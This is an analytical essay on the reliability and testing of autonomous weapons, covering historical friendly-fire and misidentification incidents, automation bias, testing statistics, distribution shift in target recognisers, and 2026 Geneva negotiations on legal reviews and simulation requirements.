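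On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft and ships at once and display them to the crew. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the sequence of events in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

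The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from a joint civilian and military airfield. A crew member queried its identification signal and saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not transmitting this code. The equipment may have picked up another aircraft's signal, because its range setting stayed on the airfield until somebody moved it by hand. The crew member announced an F-14, and only one officer disputed this, suggesting it was a commercial aircraft. The airliner kept approaching and did not answer the ship's warnings.

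The captain received correct altitudes for the airliner until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, although it was actually climbing. Twenty to thirty seconds later, the captain decided to fire. The airliner was then nine miles away and above 13,000 feet.

Aegis had worked as designed, and its data were accurate. The crew believed something their own system contradicted, so their error was not automation bias. Crowe found the mistaken altitude the most puzzling error but doubted that it decided the outcome, because he thought the captain would have had to treat the approaching aircraft as a threat anyway. He held Iran mainly responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*, however, reports that investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found that the flight profile was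 consistent with a commercial aircraft, and that only one of the ship's requests for identification was specifically coded for the airliner. This weakens Crowe's inference from the airliner's silence. ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992) includes the resolution in which its council attributed the destruction to "errors in identification".

Supporters of automation can fairly point out that software reading the radar data would not have mistaken a climb for a descent. But Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, so an automatic version would have had to act on the same ambiguous signs, such as the airfield, the course and the missing reply, under whatever rule its designers had chosen. Crowe made the more modest recommendation that the Navy examine whether the large display could show if an aircraft was ascending or descending, which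 the crew had to work out from a series of numbers during a battle.

Crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two American fighters, fired at them and hit one. Crowe had cleared the captain of the Vincennes, but Task & Purpose reports that investigators called the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and thought that people at several levels could have prevented the incident.

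### Automation bias and the September 2026 draft

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient scrutiny. Hawley traces it partly to boredom. After 2003 an American general asked him how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After long periods without errors, operators come to think that checking is unnecessary, and they have had little practice at it when an error does occur.

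In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people use a computer aid by giving students a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had an aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. In an experiment closer to air defence, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were not trained crews, but the result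 is a reason to doubt that a short course on AI would make operators more careful.

States in Geneva discussed automation bias together with predictability, on the same amended draft of 5 June 2026. Judging by the comments in the United Nations transcript, paragraph 42 of the draft recommended that states take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Turkey accepted this wording because it treated reducing bias as a continuing effort and not as a guarantee. The United States wanted to drop "prevent" and "as much as possible", and to limit the paragraph to bias that may increase the risk of harm to civilians. It also suggested moving the subject to the measures on accountability, because it considered automation bias fundamentally a challenge for personnel. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked states to keep the paragraph as a starting point for binding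 rules.

The Patriot cases only partly support the American view. Crews trusted the system too much, but the Army had trained them to do so, and engineers had built an automatic mode that gave operators few chances to intervene. Hawley reports that the Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications. It has not lengthened their training substantially, and similar errors still occur in tests when events don't follow the script. Measures aimed only at personnel would not change the displays or firing modes.

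A better division of labour between people and machines can reduce the risk of accidents. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at military bases, automatically blocks fire near friendly aircraft, and a soldier also confirms each target. The two checks fail for different reasons, so an accident requires both to fail at once. However, UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) suggests that teams of people and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. In the Tornado incident, a person was also involved in the decision to fire, but relied on the machine's faulty classification.

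### One flaw in many weapons

Scharre measures a weapon's danger by its damage potential, the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. He compares four weapons that could use the same seeker to find enemy radars. Two are existing munitions, the HARM missile and the Harpy, and two are hypothetical drones.

| Weapon | Who approves each strike | How long it can stay in the air | Possible wrong strikes |
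|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The person who fires it at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | Nobody after launch | Over 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone with human approval | A remote operator | Many hours | The operator can stop after the first |
| Fully autonomous drone | Nobody after launch | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

An error in the seeker's software would be equally likely in all four, but its consequences would differ greatly. They would also multiply if an armed force bought many copies. Suppose that N drones share a flaw, that each carries M missiles and makes r wrong strikes per hour, and that people need T hours to stop them. The drones then make about N × min(rT, M) wrong strikes. In an invented example, 50 drones carry four missiles each, and each drone makes two wrong strikes per hour. If operators stop them within half an hour, they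 limit the number of wrong strikes to about 50. If they cannot reach the drones at all, the number is 200.

In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several safeguards that seemed independent. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the main power supply and the resulting tsunami flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. A fleet of weapons running identical software is vulnerable in the same way. Scharre fears "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side before anyone can stop them.

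Scharre, too, expects the variety among people to protect them from such mass errors, but this protection is weaker for operators who look at screens than for soldiers who see the world directly. According to Central Command's account of the F/A-18 incident, two batteries and a command centre made the same error at the same time, and each took the others' agreement as confirmation. Keeping a person in charge of every weapon protects a fleet against a shared flaw only if those people have a source of information that the flaw does not affect.

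### When opposing systems meet

Engineers can test a weapon against their own side's equipment, but not against the enemy's current software, because the enemy keeps it secret. Two autonomous systems may therefore interact for the first time in a crisis, and the exchange may escalate beyond control even if each system's individual responses are reasonable.

In a simple model, country A's system commits *a* drones for every enemy drone it detects, and country B's commits *b*. Each full round of reactions multiplies the forces by *a* × *b*, so they grow whenever the product is above 1. If A's designers choose 1.2 to keep a small advantage, and B's choose 0.9 to de-escalate, the product is 1.08. Ten drones then become about 100 after 30 rounds, which takes five minutes if each round lasts ten seconds. B's engineers could test their system for years against a fixed number of opponents and never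 see this growth, because it also depends on *a*, which only A knows.

The best-known real example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. American regulators concluded that a program had carried out a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours, and that high-frequency trading programs had reacted to it and driven prices down. Some researchers dispute this explanation, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre infers that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but no outside authority could stop a battle in this way. The analogy has limits, since weapons move more slowly than share prices and eventually run out of ammunition.

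Swarms, groups of munitions that coordinate with each other, would add interactions within each side's own force. A commander might watch a trial of ten munitions, which form 45 possible pairs, but a thousand munitions form almost 500,000. If two swarms meet, each munition may also react to the enemy's munitions.

An accident with autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis between states. Scharre imagines a government that sends armed autonomous drones to patrol a disputed area during a crisis, because it does not want to risk pilots or fears that the enemy will jam communications. One of the drones finds an enemy radar that fits its target profile and destroys it. The drone has identified its target correctly, but the government did not intend to open fire. Its opponent cannot easily tell whether the attack was a malfunction or an order, and has good reason to disbelieve an apology.

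In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the satellites' launch detectors. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Petrov had a few minutes to think, and his reason for doubt, his idea of how a nuclear war would begin, came from outside the system. Two autonomous systems reacting to each other within seconds would leave no time for such a judgement unless their designers had built in a pause.

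## Reliability and what testing can show

Unlike Petrov, who could question the alarm while it was sounding, people who launch an autonomous weapon have to settle most of their doubts beforehand, mainly through tests. These tests measure reliability, the probability that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions for a stated time.

A reliability figure means little unless it states the operating conditions and the length of time it covers. Suppose that a munition's electronics fail at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that the probability that they last t hours is R(t) = e^(−λt). If they fail once every 100 hours on average, they survive a two-hour flight about 98% of the time and a ten-hour flight about 90% of the time, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise either number.

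The Patriot, the air defence system that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, had failed in a different way twelve years earlier. On 25 February 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office (1992), in *Patriot Missile Defense*, traced the failure to the system's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but stored the number one tenth with a rounding error of about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million tenths, the clock was wrong by a third of a second. The radar therefore searched nearly 700 metres from the right place. The designers had expected crews to run the system for only a few hours at a time, too short for the error to matter.

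### Reliably wrong, and wrong at a known rate

The "intended function" in the definition is whatever someone has specified, and the specification may be bad. Suppose engineers build a munition to attack tracked vehicles above a certain size. On the test range it hits every tank and ignores every lorry, but in the field it also hits every bulldozer. The munition is reliable because it does what the specification requires, and anyone who had read the specification could have predicted that it would hit bulldozers. An operator who knows only that it "attacks tanks" would find it unpredictable, even though it is reliable.

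Conversely, a weapon can be unreliable but predictable, such as a munition with a known dud rate, which a commander can plan for. If each munition has a 5% chance of failing to explode, independently of the others, and an army fires 1,000, there will nearly always be between 36 and 64 duds. Those duds can still kill people years later, which is why some rules on mines include numerical reliability limits.

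A single figure such as "99% reliable" also doesn't distinguish between ignoring a real target, which wastes an opportunity, and attacking an ambulance, which kills the people inside. Testers can separate these errors by reporting P(match | target) and P(match | civilian object). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so a buyer who asks only for a high overall score may get a weapon that rarely overlooks a tank but attacks buses too often.

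### How much a clean record proves

Wrong strikes should be rare, so even a dangerous weapon may pass every test. Let p be the unknown probability of failure in one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers want to know how large p could be before a clean record becomes implausible, and by convention they draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

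p ≈ 3/n.

If a weapon completes n tests without a failure, statisticians have 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would have given testers less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The rule is well known in medicine, where James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983) to doctors who had seen no complications from a treatment.

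| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1%, or one in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or one in 1,000 |
| 150,000 | 0.002%, or one in 50,000 |

The last row gives the error rate at which the loitering weapon in the earlier example would have a 1% chance of a wrong match on its large mission. To show that rate, testers would have to present the weapon with 150,000 civilian vehicles and see no mistakes. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to show a rate below one in 1,000.

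Developers of self-driving cars face the same statistical problem. The American death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. Car companies can at least test on the roads where their customers will drive, whereas armies in peacetime cannot test a weapon on the battlefield where they will use it.

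The number n should also include only the trials that test for the error in question. If 2,900 of 3,000 trials involve enemy vehicles and 100 involve civilian ones, then n is 100 for wrongful attacks on civilian vehicles, and a clean record shows that the weapon wrongly attacks fewer than 3% of them.

The simple rule also assumes that trials are independent, which photographs rarely are. Suppose testers fly a drone over a town 30 times and record 100 civilian vehicles on each flight. This gives them 3,000 images, but those from the same flight share the same light, dust and camera. A standard correction divides the number of images, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between results from the same flight. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, and the 3,000 images are equivalent to only about 144 independent trials. The testers have then shown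 that the failure rate is below about 2%, a limit about twenty times higher than the simple rule gives.

### Why the figure holds only for what was tested

The limit of 3/n applies to the mixture of conditions in the tests. Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 trials without a failure, 2,970 in a desert and 30 in snow. Testers can rule out failure rates above about one in 1,000 for that mixture, but only rates above about 10% for snow alone. An army using the weapon in snow gets almost no assurance from the desert trials unless engineers can explain why snow makes no difference. They cannot assume this, because a learned recogniser may fail sharply when conditions shift.

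A software update also weakens the figure, because the old trials tested a different program. Earlier tests of an engine still count after a mechanic replaces a bolt with an identical one, but retraining a recogniser may change millions of parameters at once, and engineers cannot tell from the new values which outputs will differ. An army that updates its weapon every month and runs 300 trials without a failure on each version has 3,600 such trials after a year. Unless it can show that the versions behave alike, it knows only that the current one fails less than 1% of the time.

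Correcting only part of a program can make its errors worse. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel (1992) pointed out that programmers had improved the Patriot's time conversion before the Dhahran attack, but only in some parts of the code. The system used the difference between two times. When both contained the same error, most of it cancelled out, but after the partial correction it no longer did.

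Engineers can recover some of the old evidence by running the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes. Where the outputs agree, the earlier results carry over, and engineers can inspect the scenes where they differ. This is cheap for a recogniser, but a complete weapon has to fly, search and strike, which makes testing it expensive. The method also works less well each time engineers correct every failure and test again on the same scenes, because they gradually fit the recogniser to the test. They therefore need to hold back some scenes that the developers have never seen.

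### What simulation adds

Engineers can run a million encounters in simulation without hurting anyone. They can include scenes too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a school bus stopping beside a tank under fire, and repeat a failure exactly to find its cause. Simulation is probably the only practical way to test weapons that need tens of thousands of trials.

But a simulation can only contain what somebody has put into it. Let δ be the share of real encounters with some relevant feature that the simulator does not reproduce. In the worst case the weapon fails in all of them. After N clean simulated trials, testers can then conclude with 95% confidence only that

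p ≤ 3/N + δ.

With a million trials, the first term almost vanishes. But if one real encounter in 200 contains something the simulator lacks, the limit stays at 0.5% however many simulated trials are run. To estimate δ, testers have to compare the simulation with reality, and the same rule applies to that comparison. If 300 real scenes all match their simulated versions, δ is below about 1%.

Simulation is more convincing for a weapon's guidance than for its choice of targets. Engineers have checked the equations for a missile's flight for decades, so a simulated trajectory deserves a good deal of confidence. Nobody has comparable equations for how people in a town under attack will move, dress or load their vehicles.

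Test equipment can also share a flaw with the weapon. Early in the Second World War, the American Mark 14 torpedo ran about ten feet too deep and passed under its targets. The Navy's trials had missed this partly because the depth recorder sat in much the same position as the torpedo's depth sensor, so the flow of water distorted both readings in the same way. In 1942, submariners in Western Australia found the error by firing torpedoes through a fishing net and measuring the height of the holes. If the same people design a simulator and make the training images for a weapon's target-recognition software, tests in the simulator could miss an error for a similar reason.

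Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), the coalition's March statement to the Group, warned that realistic simulations could indicate only how "simpler, deterministic" systems would behave, and that more complex ones could not be reliably tested this way. The warning about complexity is sound, but the limits of testing depend on how many different situations matter and how well testers can sample them, not on whether a system is deterministic. An image recogniser with frozen parameters is deterministic, since it gives the same output for the same image, yet nobody can show it every image it might meet. Ordinary statistics work well for a fuse that fails at random, even though it is not deterministic.

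Testing also takes time, and governments are trying to buy military AI faster. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) presented a report on this in Geneva in March 2026. According to UNODA's description (2026), the report examines how states are changing their procurement to speed up adoption, and argues that they should use those changes to put their legal obligations into practice. Procurement is a good time to do so because, before signing a contract, a buyer can still demand particular trials, access to the results and new tests after each update. But the reforms could easily have the opposite effect if armed forces save time by testing less.

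### The argument over "realistic" simulations

States in Geneva agreed that they should test autonomous weapons, but not on how to describe the tests. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* called for "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". When the CCW GGE on LAWS discussed the clause on 2 September 2026, as paragraph 40(a) of the 5 June draft with the Chair's August suggestions, it no longer included the word "realistic". According to the United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch thought it unclear what would count as a realistic simulation. He also wanted to limit testing to simulations so that no battlefield would become a testing ground.

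Ireland wanted to restore the word because it considered purely virtual simulations too weak a basis for confidence in how a system would perform in changing situations. In the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Australia also asked to restore it, and Mexico argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine supported the clause as it stood, but called evaluation through realistic simulations pivotal and said the simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

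Russia proposed testing that would assess the weapons' performance, "including within simulations in the operational environment". India backed this, and South Korea was open to it. The quoted phrase can mean a computer model of the battlefield or a trial on the battlefield itself. Brazil would have preferred to keep the word "realistic" and, without naming Russia, cautioned against any further change to the wording that might suggest testing in real operations.

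The statistics make the danger Brazil had in mind easy to understand. Combat provides the conditions that peacetime testers lack, so a developer has a strong reason to treat the first uses of a weapon as trials. Failures in such trials kill people. They also provide poor data, since an army often cannot find out who was in the vehicle its munition hit, and may record a wrong strike as a success.

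The ICRC preferred "realistic", but as a compromise it proposed simulations that are, as far as feasible, representative of the expected operational environment and able to assess performance in it. Belgium, Singapore and Panama supported this version, and Mexico and Ireland were favourable. It is also the best of the proposals on technical grounds, because the rule of 3/n depends on trials that resemble the encounters the weapon will have, and a scene can look very realistic and still be untypical. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, noted that the draft no longer had the word "variable" before "environments". It feared that states could then test in a narrow range of places, as in the example of the desert and the snow, and suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead.

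The United Kingdom asked whether simulation was always necessary and proposed adding "when necessary". A state may not need simulation if it can establish a weapon's performance by other means. This is reasonable for a naval gun with decades of live firings against target drones, but much less so for a munition that searches a town. Spain would have ended the clause after "testing and evaluation".

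The United States proposed a larger change. It denied that humanitarian law contains any abstract duty to understand a weapon, and proposed that states should test, "as appropriate", to assess the systems' reliability, including how they identify, select and engage targets. It tied this testing to compliance with the rules on attacks. The American text would at least have named reliability as the property to test. But nobody in the day's debate proposed a number of trials, a level of confidence or a maximum rate of wrong strikes, so a state could have satisfied any of the proposed versions by running ten good simulations.

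### Legal review of new and modified weapons

The legal review of a weapon also uses test results. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that are party to it to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The reviewers are the state's own officials, usually military lawyers with technical advisers. They may reject a weapon, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns. For a rifle, they can rely on a few stable facts about the bullet and its accuracy. For an autonomous weapon, they also need to know how often it mistakes civilian objects for targets, in which surroundings, and how many trials support the answer. They cannot set sensible conditions if they are told only that the weapon was tested successfully.

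Other states cannot check these reviews. The draft encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. The United Kingdom found paragraph 39(a) particularly valuable for this exchange, because it could build confidence in the standards states apply. But states can exchange practices without sharing results. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record before the adoption that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

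Delegations also disagreed about who has to carry out reviews. Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, wanted "should" in place of "must". Norway refused to weaken the verb because the draft already limited the duty to each state's own obligations. Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

Updates raised a harder problem. Paragraph 39(b) of the amended draft would have extended reviews to developments and modifications with a "substantial impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Pakistan argued that reviewing such changes matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Brazil's reason was that these systems evolve continuously. Switzerland pointed out that paragraph 39(a) did not explicitly cover modifications. Chile called the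 clause on modifications non-negotiable.

New Zealand supported reviewing modified systems but considered the wording circular, because a state may need a review to find out whether a modification has a substantial impact. It preferred to cover any modification that "may affect" the relevant functions, but could also accept "material" as the threshold. The United Kingdom also favoured "material", because it is more familiar to people who conduct reviews. The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep "substantial" so that minor changes would not automatically lead to a review. Stop Killer Robots had already asked in March to delete "significant", the qualifier in the December version, which it considered too permissive.

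New Zealand's point is partly statistical. If an update doubles the rate of wrong matches from 1% to 2%, testers need about 2,300 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Nobody can tell before testing, from the size of the update or the programmers' description of it, whether the change is substantial. A workable rule would therefore require a standard set of tests after every update, and a full legal review if the results change by more than a fixed amount. The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, already calls for new testing after changes to a system. None of the wordings before the Group separated these two stages, although "may affect" comes closest to requiring tests after every update.

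Russia called paragraph 39(b) superfluous because it thought the concept of a legal review already covered modified weapons. The United States wanted to add the word "new" to paragraph 39(a), in line with the Protocol, and either delete 39(b) or narrow it. Under its narrower wording, states should review modifications that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful. Both governments could have accepted deleting 39(b), but for nearly opposite reasons. If only "new" weapons need a review, someone must first decide whether an existing munition with updated software counts as new.

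The American proposal has some merit, and Brazil and Norway were willing to study it. It would spare states a legal review of every faster processor or better battery and let lawyers concentrate on changes that might alter their conclusion. Its weakness is that officials deciding whether to call for a review must first judge whether the change might affect the weapon's legality, which is the question the review is meant to answer. If an update makes target-recognition software worse at telling farm machinery from armoured vehicles, the weapon may no longer be lawful to use in farming country. The officials will know this only if someone has tested the new version on farm machinery.

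### What the September report left out

Legal reviews stayed in the text, in paragraph 37 according to Turkey's statement shortly before the adoption, but the clause on modified systems was removed. The following week, at the preparatory session for the Review Conference, France said the adopted report lacked, among other things, legal reviews of modified systems and the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States also said the Group had needed more time for several questions, including when and how to review modifications.

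In den Bosch told the same meeting that the measures against risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons. This aim is sensible, but without technical detail on testing, each government can decide how much evidence counts as understanding. Human Rights Watch called the report as a whole "significantly watered down". The testing requirements in the earlier drafts were not very demanding either. Keeping the word "realistic" would not have obliged anyone to run more trials, but removing the clause on modifications leaves a gap, because armed forces may change a weapon's software many times after its first review.

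In November the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, examined what the report means for manufacturers. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) found in *Human Responsibility and Accountability* that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous functions. They called for continuous legal review of materially modified systems and for stronger technical standards. Such a standard could specify details that diplomats did not discuss, including how many civilian objects a recognition system must be tested on, in what mix of conditions, and how much its results may worsen after an update before another legal review is required.

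## Brittleness when conditions change

A learned recogniser can be brittle, meaning that it performs well in familiar conditions but fails sharply in others. A standard for testing would therefore need to specify the mix of conditions. In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When engineers gave it data from a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence score was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

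### Shortcuts in the training data

A recogniser will use anything that separated the classes in its training images, because nothing in the training procedure limits it to features that a person would consider relevant.

Suppose half the training images show military vehicles and half civilian ones. A vehicle's shape indicates the right label in 90% of the images, and the ground under it does so in 95%, because the photographers mostly found military vehicles on mud and civilian ones on tarmac. If the two clues err independently, the best way to combine them is to weight each by ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is how often the clue is right. The ground then has a weight of about 2.9 and the shape about 2.2, so the ground determines the label whenever the two disagree. The recogniser with the lowest possible error therefore ignores the shape and is right 95% of the time.

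This recogniser misses every tank in a town where everything drives on tarmac, and mistakes every tractor for a tank in farming country after rain. Going by shape would still have given the right answer nine times out of ten. Testers who took their images from the same collection would measure 95% again and not notice the problem. Real recognisers combine thousands of clues, so they rarely fail this completely, but the cause is the same.

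In an often-repeated story that nobody has traced to a real experiment, an army trains a network to find tanks and discovers that it has only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately produced this effect in 2016 by training a classifier on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. The classifier then labelled huskies in snow as wolves. John Zech and colleagues reported an unintended case in 2018, when they tested networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

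Engineers call a difference between the data in training and the data in use a distribution shift. If x is an image and y its correct label, the probability of meeting the two together is

P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x|y).

Fog, a new camera or fresh camouflage changes how each kind of vehicle looks, P(x|y). Moving a weapon from a front line to a city changes the share of vehicles that are military, P(y). The correct label for the same picture can change too. Russian troops in Ukraine have ridden into assaults on motorcycles and in civilian cars, which a data set from before the war would have labelled as civilian. A sharper camera does not help with that, because a vehicle's appearance no longer shows whether it is military.

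### How military data go wrong

*Known Unknowns*, a study for UNIDIR by Holland Michel (2021), says that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its engineers used to develop and test it. Such data are hard to get in war, because dust and damage degrade sensors and the enemy hides its equipment or deceives the system.

Some of the problems begin long before the battle, with the training data. Images of the newest military vehicles are scarce because armies do not let opponents photograph them. Images also go out of date. In the spring of 2024, Russian crews began to weld large metal sheds over their tanks as protection against drones, which made them look more like barns. A recogniser trained on pictures from 2023 would have had no similar images to learn from.

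Data from one region may also represent another poorly. In a 2021 collection of tests called WILDS, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained a model to distinguish 62 types of building and land use in satellite images taken before 2013. It was right about 60% of the time on new images from the same years, 53% of the time on images from 2016 onwards, and only 32% of the time on the later images from Africa. An army that looked only at such a model's average accuracy across all regions would not know how badly it might do in the region where the army was about to fight.

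The war in Ukraine has made some military data much more plentiful. By the end of 2024 OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected about two million hours of footage. Developers can train AI systems on this footage, but it comes from one war, and drone crews mostly film places where they expect to find the enemy. The footage probably shows far fewer school buses than tanks, although a weapon used near a city would have to recognise both.

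Even the failures that Holland Michel considers impossible to anticipate often have familiar causes. Armies expect snow in winter and expect opponents to modify their vehicles, so they can test in snow and collect new images each month, but they cannot prepare this way for a change that nobody has thought of.

### The same recogniser where most vehicles are civilian

A weapon can also become much less trustworthy even when its recogniser works exactly as it did in testing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a recogniser examines 10,000 vehicles in each place, detects 98% of the military ones and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones.

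| Share of vehicles that are military | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct matches | 4,900 | 980 | 98 |
| Wrong matches | 100 | 180 | 198 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 98% | 84% | 33% |

If π is the share of vehicles that are military, the probability that a match is correct is

0.98π / (0.98π + 0.02(1 − π)).

When half the vehicles are military, 98 out of 100 matches are correct, but when only 1% are military, two out of three matches are civilian vehicles. The Patriot batteries faced this difficulty in 2003, when almost everything in the sky was friendly. To make 98% of the matches correct in the last column, engineers would have to reduce the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 2% to about one in 5,000, without missing any more military vehicles.

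Matches would be less reliable if conditions changed how the vehicles look. If haze lowered the detection rate for military vehicles to 80% and raised the rate at which other vehicles are wrongly flagged to 6%, the share of matches that are correct would fall from 98% to 93% where half the vehicles are military, and from 33% to 12% where 1% are.

Engineers can correct for a change in the mix of military and civilian vehicles if they know the new mix. Suppose a recogniser trained on equal numbers of each gives a vehicle a 98% probability of being military, which is odds of 49 to 1. Where only one vehicle in 100 is military, engineers must divide those odds by 99, which gives about 0.5 to 1, or 33%. They could then set the system to require much stronger evidence before it strikes, but it would also miss more real targets. The larger difficulty is that somebody has to supply the current share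 of military vehicles. An hour after an armoured column leaves a town, that share may have fallen from 50% to nearly zero, and a munition already in the air would still be using the old figure.

### Measurements under changed conditions

Object detectors, which find and label things in a picture, have become much less sensitive to changes in appearance. In 2019 Claudio Michaelis and colleagues found that standard detectors kept only 30 to 60% of their original performance when artificial snow, fog, blur and other disturbances were added to ordinary photographs. In 2023 Xiaofeng Mao and colleagues published COCO-O, a test with real pictures unlike the usual ones, including scenes in bad weather, drawings and toys. On this test, a widely used detector from 2015 lost 55.7% of its score, while EVA, a much larger model trained on far more images, lost only about a tenth.

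Part of the gain may come from larger training collections that cover more subjects, so it may not carry over to subjects that are rare on the public internet. Peter Robicheaux and colleagues examined this in 2025 with Roboflow100-VL, a set of 100 specialised image collections. On the hardest medical images, two leading models scored below 2% when given no examples from those collections. Infrared images of camouflaged vehicles are probably rare on the internet too. EVA also has about a billion parameters, which is a lot for the computer in a cheap munition.

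Few figures for military systems have been published. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the American military's software for finding targets in imagery. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%. Newer versions may well do better, but the comparison is still useful because it separates average performance from performance in snow. A buyer who knew only the average would have been unprepared for the drop.

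Brittleness would matter less if a weapon could detect unfamiliar conditions and hold its fire. Existing detection methods mostly look for data that differ statistically from the training data. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes situations that these methods are poorly suited to catch, in which a system's behavior can change while its sensor readings, taken together, still resemble normal ones. The study introduces eight test sets with such cases. They contain readings over time rather than images, so they are more relevant to a change in how a drone's controls respond than to a drone misidentifying a truck.

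Users can miss this problem when a model answers in words. In DriveBench, a 2025 study, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues asked 12 vision-language models, which take both images and text, more than 20,000 questions about road scenes. They repeated the questions with clear images, damaged images and no images. The models often gave plausible answers when the image was damaged or missing, apparently by relying on general knowledge of roads. An operator could not tell from such an answer whether the model had used the camera image.

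### Guided drones in Ukraine

The best-known combat figures come from Ukraine. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar found that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units then needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. A year earlier, Max Makarchuk, who worked on AI for the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told Reuters that pilots steering by hand hit 30 to 50% of their targets, and that he expected about 80% with AI. The estimates for unaided pilots differ, probably because new pilots do much worse than experienced ones and jamming varies along the front.

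These figures measure how often a drone reaches a target that a person has already chosen. In most of these systems, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and the software steers the drone during the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Under the Group's definition, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon. The results show that software can follow an object through smoke, movement and loss of signal much better than an unaided pilot can, which is progress in handling changed conditions. The figures do not measure how often software would pick a civilian car if it had to choose the target.

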